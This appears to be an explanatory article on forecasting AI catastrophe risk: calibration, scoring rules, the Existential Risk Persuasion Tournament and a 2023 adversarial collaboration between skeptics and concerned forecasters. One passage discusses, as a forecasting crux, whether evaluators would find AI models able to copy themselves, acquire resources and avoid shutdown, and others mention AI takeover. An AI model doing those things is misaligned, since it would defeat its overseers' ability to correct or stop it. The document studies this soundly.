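# Do dispositional optimists and pessimists together produce calibrated estimates of AI risk?

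## What would it mean for an estimate of AI risk to be calibrated?

Estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, informally called "P(doom)", range from effectively zero to 99%. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, attributes these two extremes to the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, respectively. Organised groups of forecasters disagree less, but their typical estimates still differ by a factor of eight to 250.

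Estimates of AI risk come from surveys of AI researchers, tournaments in which forecasters compete and argue, and individuals in public debate. They usually give the probability of a stated outcome, such as extinction or the death of a large share of the world's people, by a fixed date, often 2100. A common idea is that temperament influences these estimates, so that optimists guess too low, pessimists guess too high, and a panel with both would come out about right. That is plausible enough to be worth testing. But whether the outcome happens does not show a 3% estimate to be true or false, so the test needs a standard for "about right", and the usual one is calibration.

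### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is calibrated if, in the long run, events occur as often as the forecaster's probabilities state. For example, 30% of the events given a 30% probability occur. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) uses this standard definition.

Suppose someone forecasts rain for 100 days, and it rains on 30 of them. If they say 30% every day, they are perfectly calibrated but give no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. A neighbour says 10% on 60 of the days, and it rains on 6 of those. On the other 40 days the neighbour says 60%, and it rains on 24. The neighbour is just as well calibrated and far more useful, because the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones. Forecasting researchers call this ability discrimination. Calibration without discrimination can take little effort. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*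 (2025), on questions about unlikely events, quoting the base rate (how often such events happen in general) can give better calibration than trying to work out each case. Forecasters can't do this for AI catastrophe, because it has no base rate.

Optimistic forecasters can be badly calibrated and still be fairly good at discrimination, which means telling likelier outcomes from less likely ones. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022) compared trial leaders' forecasts for their own clinical trials with the results. On average, the leaders gave a 59.6% chance of reaching the main scientific goal, but 43.3% of the trials reached it. They gave an average 72.2% chance of finishing on time, but 13.4% did. Still, when a trial that reached its main goal was paired at random with one that missed, the successful trial had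 the higher forecast about 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who knew the size of this bias could subtract most of it and keep the information in the forecasts, but nobody knows the size, or even the direction, of anyone's bias about AI catastrophe.

### Keeping score

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into one number. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. In the rain example, the person who always says 30% averages 0.21 and the neighbour averages 0.15.

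The average Brier score splits into parts, and this is the easiest way to see how calibration and discrimination fit together:

average Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

Uncertainty here is the base rate of the events multiplied by one minus that rate, so it depends only on how often they occur. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, applied the formula to 1,514 forecasts from about six years of an intelligence unit's reports. Uncertainty was 0.240, resolution 0.182 and miscalibration 0.016, which gives a Brier score of 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074. That is a very good record. The miscalibration arose mostly because the analysts gave probabilities less extreme than their knowledge justified. The forecasts covered about a year at most, and experts could later check what had happened.

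The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A perfect score is zero, and all other scores are negative. A forecast of 70% scores −0.36 if the event happens and −1.20 if it does not. The logarithmic and Brier scores are both strictly proper, as the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) sets out, so forecasters get their best expected score only by stating what they believe. Someone who believes 10% expects a Brier score of 0.09 from saying so, and a worse score of 0.10 from answering either 0% or 20%.

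The Brier and logarithmic scoring rules treat small probabilities differently. Suppose a disaster happens after one person gave it a 3% chance and another gave it 0.38%. Their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.94 and 0.99, but their logarithmic scores are −3.5 and −5.6. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend logarithmic scoring for this reason, and also because a forecaster who calls something impossible and then sees it happen gets a permanent score of minus infinity, whereas they could recover under the Brier rule.

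The weakness of the Brier score matters when people cite a general track record as evidence about rare disasters. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives an example with 50 coin-toss questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster with perfect foresight about the rare events and none about the coin tosses averages about 0.125. A forecaster who knows only the base rate of the rare events but has some skill on the coin tosses averages about 0.10, which is a better score.

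### One event, and many questions

If AI does not cause human extinction by 2100, forecasts of 0.38% and 3% will both look sensible, as will many higher ones. If it does, there will probably be nobody scoring the forecasts. In *The calibration question* (1984), Lad treated calibration as a feature of a person's whole body of opinion, not of an opinion about one event. Strictly, then, "a calibrated estimate of AI risk" is shorthand for an estimate from a person, or from a method of combining people's forecasts, whose probabilities have matched frequencies across many other questions.

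Researchers can estimate the risk of some one-off dangers from related events and established theory. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of asteroids. Researchers can use thousands of small impacts to estimate how frequency falls with size, and physics to work out what size would cause a global disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has neither a set of similar past cases nor a trustworthy theory, so estimates depend on judgment and have to be assessed by the forecaster's track record.

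Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, studied two seasons of a geopolitical tournament and describe forecasting skill as a stable trait, meaning that people who have been accurate tend to stay accurate. It does not take many everyday questions to see a difference in accuracy. By the arithmetic in *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), when two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by about 0.1, a gap of more than 0.02 in their average Brier scores over 100 questions is hard to attribute to luck.

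Small probabilities need more patience. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, a generalist with a top record in earlier tournaments, put it at 0.38%. Imagine two forecasters who give those same probabilities to each of a long series of independent events, none of which occurs. The lower forecaster gave each non-event a probability of 0.9962 and the higher one 0.97, so each non-event favours the lower forecaster by a factor of

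0.9962 / 0.97 ≈ 1.027

Each non-event multiplies the odds in favour of the lower forecaster by 1.027, so moving from even odds to 20 to 1 takes ln 20 / ln 1.027, or about 112 non-events in a row. A single occurrence would favour the higher forecaster by a factor of 3 / 0.38, or about 7.9, which would cancel the evidence from about 78 non-events. Even if 0.38% is exactly right, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one of 112 such events will occur.

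The number of non-events needed to distinguish two forecasts depends on the absolute gap between them, not their ratio. Forecasts of 0.1% and 25% differ by a factor of 250, yet ten or eleven non-events would favor the lower one by 20 to 1. Forecasts of one in a million and 1% differ by a factor of ten thousand, and reaching the same odds would take about 300.

All of this assumes that the questions are independent, which is the least realistic assumption. Answers to questions about AI tend to be correlated, since one jump in capabilities, or one effective law, would change dozens of them. A hundred such questions may provide only as much evidence about calibration as a handful of independent ones. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, found that independence also affects whether forecasters can expect to be calibrated. People who learn each outcome before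 making the next forecast can always expect to be. Forecasters get no such feedback on whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Without feedback, people can expect to be calibrated on a set of events they regard as interchangeable only if they also see the events as independent.

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a much larger number than 112. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always states the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. It would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the first forecaster scores better. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating very small risks.

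That result depends heavily on its set-up. The two forecasters answer different sets of questions, so the luck of the draw outweighs any other difference between their scores, and only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1%. If both answered the same questions, their scores would be identical on the other 99 and most of the noise would cancel. A rough calculation with the logarithmic score then suggests that telling them apart would take something like a hundred thousand questions, about a thousand of them on rare events. That is far fewer than a hundred million, but still far more than AI forecasting can supply. Seismologists, who face the same difficulty, can at least divide their forecasts into thousands of bins. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) recommends checking, before any data arrive, whether the expected amount would be enough to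 tell two forecasts apart. For forecasts of AI catastrophe by 2100, it plainly would not be.

Waiting for a disaster and seeing who predicted it is a very misleading way to judge forecasters. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that judging people only on the extreme events that occurred can discredit the most skilful forecasters, because someone who always predicts disaster looks best when one happens.

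What remains is the record on nearer questions. Hickman, who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that stating probabilities lets everyone see who is consistently wrong about shorter-run AI developments, and that someone whom AI progress keeps surprising deserves less trust when dismissing the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones too. The dispute is over whether skill at milestones carries across to catastrophe, and no record yet exists that could settle it. (Some researchers reward forecasters for predicting one another's answers instead, a substitute known as reciprocal scoring.)

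### Hopeful about what?

People in this debate use "optimist" to mean different things. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor said this was about a thousand times higher than they would accept for a techno-optimist.

"Optimism" can mean at least three separate things. Dispositional optimism is a stable tendency to expect good outcomes in general, which psychologists measure by questionnaire and which need not have anything to do with AI. The other two are the belief that AI will progress quickly and the belief that it will turn out to be safe. A cheerful engineer who thinks machines will soon outdo people at most work, but who gives a 20% chance of disaster, is an optimist in the first two senses and a pessimist in the third.

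Forecasters can agree that powerful AI is likely to arrive and still disagree about whether it will cause a catastrophe. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, a "concerned" group put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%, and a "skeptic" group put it at 0.1%. Yet both groups thought AI would probably exceed human performance in nearly all economically relevant domains by 2100. The concerned group put that probability at 88% and the skeptics put it at 90%, according to the institute's research director in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

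Field's survey of 111 AI experts supports the same conclusion. Safety researchers had the most faith in current methods and were also the most worried. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that existing methods can produce artificial general intelligence was 3.57, compared with 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for people in industry. Their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

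A person who is "optimistic" about AI progress has grounds to be more pessimistic about safety. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey that began in 2025, asks about progress and safety separately. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers one wave of the survey, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the next. In the later wave, the median expert gave a 2% chance that, at some point before 2100, AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period if progress to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. Forecasters on both sides agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time to adapt.

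### Sorting people, and what might follow

To test whether optimists and pessimists correct each other, researchers must first decide who belongs in each group. They can sort people by temperament, using a personality questionnaire, or by belief, choosing people whose estimates of AI risk are high or low, as the 2023 study did. They can also sort people by expertise, meaning what they know or have shown they can do, as the XPT did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the XPT's groups as experts in relevant fields and superforecasters with accurate short-range records.

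Neither the XPT nor the 2023 study sorted people by temperament. A group chosen for low estimates can include people of any temperament, and a superforecaster may give a low number because they are used to reasoning from base rates, not because they are optimistic. Evidence from these groups bears on dispositional optimism only if temperament predicts the estimates, which is a separate empirical question.

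People also choose whether to take part, so any panel's average depends partly on who is in it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, using a question adapted from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The researchers' median probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%. The audience's median answer before the event was in the 40–60% band. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced between the surveys, but much of the gap probably reflects who chooses to attend such an event.

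When an optimist and a pessimist discuss a risk, three things can happen. Suppose the optimist estimates it at 1%, the pessimist at 9%, and the right figure, which neither knows, is 4%. They may converge, but they could just as well settle on 8% as on 4%, and they could not tell from their agreement alone which they had done. They may polarize, so that after arguing one says 0.5% and the other 15%. Or both may keep their original estimates, in which case their errors may still partly cancel when averaged. The average here is 5%, which is closer to the right figure than either estimate.

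The errors of an optimist and a pessimist can cancel without either changing their mind, but only if the truth lies between their estimates. If the right figure had been 12%, the average of 5% would have been less accurate than the pessimist's estimate alone. For the pair to count as calibrated rather than lucky once, their errors would have to cancel across many questions whose answers someone can check.

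## Did experts and superforecasters converge when they argued about AI risk?

Experts and superforecasters argued about AI and other threats to humanity for four months in 2022, with bonuses for persuading one another, and ended about as far apart as they began. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people who held opposing views on AI and who worked on the question for eight weeks, talking regularly by video call. Their estimates moved a little closer together, but mostly for reasons that had little to do with the other side's arguments.

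Both studies came close to the case in which two people argue and each keeps their original estimate, though neither sorted people by temperament.

### The 2022 tournament

Shortly before the XPT began, Karger and colleagues argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and it is hard to find nearer events that can stand in for the outcome. The XPT was meant to improve on those tournaments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, its organisers wanted to find out whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. They paid bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and also accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

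The tournament had 172 questions and 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. (The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reverses the superforecaster and expert counts.) The experts included well-published AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study existential risk in general, according to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. Only some of the 80 were AI experts, so the expert medians for AI are based on a smaller group.

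The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams that contained only experts or only superforecasters. In the third stage, the organisers merged these teams so that experts and superforecasters argued with each other. In the last stage, each team read another team's written summary of its reasoning, and participants could revise their forecasts again.

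The table gives the median probabilities for 2100. "Catastrophe" means that more than 10% of people die within five years, and "extinction" includes cases where fewer than 5,000 people survive.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Extinction, any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
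| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |

The Forecasting Research Institute reported that, in percentage points, the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. The ratios, however, were similar. AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at about eight times the superforecasters' figure, and nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at about seven times the superforecasters' figure. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and pathogens. So part of the dispute seems to be about how easily humanity could die out from any cause, and arguments about AI alone would not settle that part.

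The wording of a question can also enormously change people's estimates of very small probabilities. In a related survey of the public, people gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when asked for percentages. An institute employee, replying to readers in a personal capacity, thought the tournament's participants would be less susceptible, because experts had mostly formed their views already and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems reasonable, but it was a guess, and even a much smaller effect could matter when the estimates in dispute are 0.38% and 3%.

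Few people changed their minds during the tournament. Karger (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, describes the convergence as minimal, and the institute found the same even among the most active participants. The two groups did converge on at least one narrower question, about computing power in 2030. Experts began with much higher forecasts than superforecasters and lowered them after discussion, while superforecasters raised theirs slightly. One reader who noticed this thought the experts' forecasts had been too low to begin with, so moving towards the superforecasters made them less accurate.

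### Why so few people changed their minds

Many participants left before the end. A reader of the institute's announcement gave the dropout rates as 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. If those rates apply to the original groups, about 72 superforecasters and 39 experts remained, so superforecasters outnumbered experts by nearly two to one while the groups were supposed to be persuading each other. One participant recalled that the two groups met only after months of work, when the rules no longer required anyone to post. Dropout probably reduced the amount of argument, but it can't be the main reason why the groups converged so little, since the people who argued most didn't move much either.

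Dropout and self-selection may affect the medians more. People who sign up for and finish a four-month tournament on existential risk are probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues. This applies particularly to experts, because superforecasters already made forecasts in their spare time.

Several participants blamed the format. One said they had often changed their mind in conversation but couldn't recall doing so in a comment thread, and had wanted to set up calls. Another usually waited more than a week for feedback and by then had forgotten the details. The same person spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, found other people's notes hard to follow, and felt no connection with a team of a dozen mostly anonymous users. These are a few people's recollections, but it would be hard to persuade anyone of anything complicated in the setting they describe.

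Team loyalty may also have made people stubborn, as one participant suggested. This is plausible because people built a case with others like themselves before they met the opposing group. Testing the idea would require a comparison group that worked in mixed teams from the start.

The experts also came disproportionately from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often treat AI as a leading danger. About 42% of experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Many of these experts had presumably heard the main arguments about AI risk years earlier and reached a settled view. There is little sign that they pushed up the expert median. The AI experts' 3% is lower than the 5% median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, though that survey also counted severe disempowerment.

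Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a more psychological account. They say the lack of movement is less puzzling if participants were boundedly rational, with limited time and attention, and looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed. It would be puzzling in ideal reasoners who patiently weighed weak evidence about the distant future. A bad forecast for 2100 is also almost certain not to embarrass the person who made it, unlike one for 2024, which may soon do so.

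Two findings support this account. The strongest believers in AI risk made particularly extreme long-run forecasts, but not short-run ones, and they overestimated other participants' long-run forecasts. The overestimates are better evidence because the researchers could check them against the actual forecasts. The extreme long-run forecasts are harder to interpret, since an unbiased person who expects AI to be harmless until 2040 and very dangerous afterwards would produce the same pattern. Both findings concern only the more worried participants, so we can't tell from them whether the less worried ones were also looking for confirmation.

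A simpler explanation is that discussion gave people little new evidence. Even ideal reasoners who start with different estimates can remain far apart after seeing the same facts. Suppose a superforecaster at 0.38% and an expert at 3% both learn something that is three times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. Each should triple their odds, which takes the superforecaster to 1.1% and the expert to 8.5%. The ratio between their estimates hardly changes, and the gap in percentage points nearly triples. Neither group had a record that gave the other a strong reason to defer, either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025.

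Some critics thought the superforecasters hadn't properly heard the case for AI risk. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote that a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, was probably too little even for a smart person to absorb the arguments. Peter McCluskey, a participant, hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning and admitted he had been unprepared to explain why AI deserved more attention. The institute designed its next study partly to test these criticisms.

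### A second attempt, with more conversation

The 2023 study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together on how to test their disagreement. It ran from 1 April to 31 May. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 skeptics from XPT participants who had put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1%, choosing people who reasoned carefully and worked well with others. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field, and the organisers expected them to give estimates above 10%. The search for concerned participants began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

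The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This outcome differs from AI extinction in the XPT, so the two sets of numbers are not directly comparable.

The organisers tried to fix most of what participants had disliked about the XPT. The skeptics read a series of essays on the case for AI risk and could question specialists in three hour-long sessions. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group, in which the two summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might change their minds. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in when the online discussion became combative. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project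 and the median concerned participant spent 31, partly because the skeptics had more to read and partly because they chose to spend longer on their forecasts.

The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. These shifts closed about a fifth of the gap in percentage points, but the concerned group's median was still about 167 times the skeptics'.

The individual forecasts make this look less like persuasion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six gave policy as the reason, and two of these said that the public and official response to AI risk that spring had been stronger than they expected. GPT-4 had just come out, and many leading figures in AI had signed a public statement about the danger. One of the two halved an estimate of 60%, partly because of this change in mood. A fourth participant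 cited new evidence about how often other human species died out after *Homo sapiens* arrived. A fifth, after the discussions, gave more weight to futures in which AI takes over without killing everyone. The sixth gave no reason.

Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one changed an estimate only to correct a typo. Their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, while their median rose. There was no comparison group that followed the news but didn't take part in the debate, so it is hard to attribute much of the movement on either side to the debate.

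The strict definition of existential catastrophe might also explain the gap, since a skeptic could expect AI to kill billions of people but leave survivors in remote places. The researchers checked this by asking for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The skeptics' median rose to 1% and the concerned group's to 32%. So the strict definition accounts for some of the difference, but the medians still differed by a factor of 32.

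Rosenberg and colleagues then considered four possible causes of the disagreement: poor engagement, different expectations about the next few years, different expectations about the long run, and deeper differences in how people reason.

### Did the two sides understand each other?

In a survey at the end, participants listed the best arguments for each side, and the two groups' lists mostly matched. For the skeptical side, both groups said roughly that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everybody is very hard, and that the arguments for AI risk are theoretical. For the concerned side, both included the arguments that progress is fast, that nobody knows how to make powerful AI reliably do what people want, and that companies have reasons to be careless.

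Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied with the concerned participants, and one was dissatisfied. Six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the skeptics, and three were dissatisfied. Some people on both sides complained that the other side had misunderstood them or had its facts wrong.

In their summary, Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the first hypothesis, but in their conclusion they call it strong. "Moderate" seems right, because listing an argument doesn't take much understanding of it, and the researchers themselves judged how similar the lists were. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary also noticed that the skeptics' version of the concerned case left out an important argument, that humanity's survival would require many things to go right. This was the first argument on the concerned group's own list.

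Still, the study makes it hard to believe that differences in exposure explain most of the gap. These skeptics had spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, on top of the XPT, and their median estimate rose by 0.02 percentage points.

### What could change their minds by 2030?

The second hypothesis was that the groups expected different things to happen in the next few years. If so, events would gradually settle the argument. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the main risk. Participants spent about ten minutes forecasting each of 33 cruxes, and about an hour on each of four more detailed questions. For each crux, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely they would consider existential catastrophe if the event happened.

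A good crux needs an answer that is uncertain and that would make a difference. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the typical strength of a concerned participant's best crux with someone who starts at 25% and considers an event with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the person's estimate falls to 6.2%. If it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. These numbers fit together, because the two possible later estimates must average out to the present one:

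0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

To measure how useful the answer would be, the researchers calculated its value of information. This is the improvement in logarithmic score that someone expects from learning the answer. When an estimate changes from p to q, the expected improvement, judged by the new estimate, is

D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

In the example, D is 0.123 if the event happens and 0.0057 if it doesn't. Weighting these by their probabilities gives

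0.2 × 0.123 + 0.8 × 0.0057 ≈ 0.029

For comparison, learning for certain whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe would be worth 0.562 to someone who puts the probability at 25%. The crux provides about 5% of that information. The share is small, even though one answer could cut the estimate by three quarters, because that answer is unlikely and the likely one changes the estimate by less than five points.

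The median concerned participant's best crux was worth 5.3% of the maximum, and the median skeptic's was worth 9.5%. These figures use each person's own best crux, which differed between people. Among questions due by 2030, the concerned group as a whole would learn most from whether at least three of five named alignment researchers had halved their own estimates of existential catastrophe. Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The skeptics would learn most from whether the median XPT superforecaster had raised their estimate of AI extinction to at least 5%. Each group would therefore learn most from a change of mind by people like themselves. The median skeptic would not update at all if the alignment researchers changed their minds.

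Changing your mind because people whose reasoning you trust have changed theirs by 2030 probably isn't simple deference, since they have probably seen something that would convince you too. But relying on people you already trust limits what one group can do to persuade the other. Several popular topics were also poor cruxes. The median person in each group would learn nothing about AI risk from whether US economic growth averaged 4% a year to 2030, or whether the US government required testing of AI systems before release.

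### Why the best shared crux closes only 5% of the gap

The strongest shared crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. METR, then called ARC Evals, is an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. This question was the best available crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant, counting two slightly different versions together.

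Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this crux's median effect with a pair of participants, a skeptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael. Blake started at 0.20% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators find the abilities, Yael would rise to 30.5% and Blake to 0.22%, widening the gap to 30.3 points. If they don't, Yael would fall to 19.4% and Blake would barely move, narrowing the gap to 19.2 points.

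Yael gave the finding a 31.5% chance and Blake gave it 15%. The researchers combined these into 22.2%, using the geometric mean of the odds. The expected gap is then

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

That is about one point, or just under 5%, less than the original gap. Rosenberg and colleagues report a gap of 21.48 points and a reduction of 5.35%. The discrepancy is unimportant and apparently arose because they measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale, then applied the percentage reduction to the original gap.

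The effect is small largely because anyone who expects their estimate to move in a particular direction should already have moved it. One skeptic in the study thought there was about a 50% chance that events over the next seven years would change their forecast, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. During a call, they realized this meant their forecast was already too low, and they multiplied it by ten.

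The same rule applies to Yael. By Yael's own probabilities, the expected gap after the METR question is answered is still 22.7 points, but by Blake's it is 20.9. The gap is expected to narrow only because Blake thinks the alarming finding is less likely than Yael does. In practice, this crux would bring the two closer mainly by reassuring Yael if there is no alarming finding.

Learning the answer to a question could close most of the gap between two people's forecasts only if they disagreed sharply about the answer but agreed about what it would mean. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with two invented people, Alice and Bob. Alice puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 1%, and Bob puts it at 40%. They also disagree about whether AI will cause explosive economic growth by 2030, which Alice thinks is 1% likely and Bob thinks is 44% likely. Both think extinction is 90% likely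 if the growth happens and very unlikely if it doesn't, so they would agree almost completely about the risk once they knew whether it had happened.

The real participants disagreed sharply about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The median probability was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the skeptics. But unlike Alice and Bob, they did not agree on what such growth would mean for AI risk. Ten of the 22 thought it would be a sign of higher risk, eight thought it would be a sign of lower risk, and four saw no connection. Some reasoned that an AI capable of this would be powerful enough to be dangerous, and others that people must have kept it under control to get so much out of it. Learning the answer would be expected to move the median pair's risk estimates further apart.

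Another limit is the skeptics' low starting point, because someone at 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance to events that would raise their estimate above 1%. Most skeptics could name such events. For example, the median skeptic would go from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators found the dangerous abilities in the METR question, but gave that finding only a 1% chance. The study also took place seven years before 2030, while the main question ran to 2100.

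These calculations depend on forecasts that may be unreliable. One question was about two disasters caused by AI, the second larger than the first. Concerned participants' median estimate of existential catastrophe if these happened was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent an hour on a version with a few clarifications. The disasters would be a reason for more worry under the first estimate but less under the second. Concerned participants also generally predicted that new AI policies wouldn't change their estimates much, yet some lowered their estimates that same spring because of policy.

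So the evidence on the second hypothesis is that none of the near-term questions the participants thought of would settle much on its own. Several surprises together might have a larger effect, but the researchers didn't ask what people would think if, say, evaluators found dangerous abilities and AI had also caused a disaster.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups disagreed mainly about timing, and their long-run forecasts were much closer. The researchers asked about a broader set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or average well-being falling below 4 out of 10. The skeptics' median implied a 30% chance of at least one of these over the next thousand years, and the concerned group's implied 40%.

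| Period | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None of these by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

(The columns don't add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median.)

Both groups expected AI to outperform people at nearly all mental work by 2100, but they gave very different dates for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics explained the delay by predicting that some important tasks would keep needing people, as had happened with self-driving cars, and that robotics would lag behind mental abilities. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 and then not deploy it widely, because of cost or a collective decision. The concerned group gave this a 4% chance.

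This agreement has some practical importance. Many skeptics objected to the idea that they weren't worried, and one said that a 1% risk is a high risk. But the closeness of the 30% and 40% estimates doesn't by itself make them more reliable. Part of the agreement comes from widening the question to include bad but survivable outcomes. The medians for deliberate extermination of humanity by AI before 2100 were 0.02% and 12%. Forecasts for 3023 are also even harder to check than forecasts for 2100. Two groups that trust their intuitions less over longer periods might both drift towards middling numbers without sharing any knowledge.

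### Different ways of reasoning

The fourth hypothesis was that the disagreement went beyond AI. The skeptics tended to start from the view that the world usually changes slowly and dramatic predictions usually fail. The concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would end a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years or that people would go on living safely beside something much smarter than themselves.

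Teshi, a concerned participant, described how different assumptions about what happens by default affect the arithmetic. Skeptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, which gives a low risk. Concerned people list the things that must go right for humanity to survive and multiply those probabilities, which gives a high risk. For example, five independent steps at 60% each have a combined probability of about 8%, which a skeptic would take as the chance of extinction and a concerned person as the chance of survival. The multiplication is correct in both cases, but it doesn't show which default is right.

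Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the concerned group was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the institute's summary objected that this is a general difference in outlook only if the same people also trust such arguments on other subjects. If they trust them only on AI, it may be special pleading. Another reader thought the difference followed from the positions themselves, since anyone who predicts a break with the past has to offer a theory of why it will happen. The study covered only AI, so its results can't settle which explanation is right. The researchers suggest that professional training, social incentives and personality may also contribute, but they didn't measure these.

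A third reader went further, concluding that an argument's failure to persuade smart people with excellent forecasting records is a sign that it is weak, especially when those people have little to lose by accepting it. This view has some merit, since superforecasters had less invested in the answer than people who had built careers around AI safety.

However, the way the researchers recruited participants weakens the inference. The skeptics had put the risk below 1% in the XPT, which had already exposed them to months of argument about it. Any superforecaster persuaded by those arguments would probably have been above 1% and so ineligible. The concerned group were mostly recommended by people who knew them as good advocates for their position. People recruited from both ends of a dispute tend to be hard to persuade, and superforecasters or AI experts with less extreme views might have responded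 differently to the same eight weeks.

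## Is the disagreement a matter of temperament?

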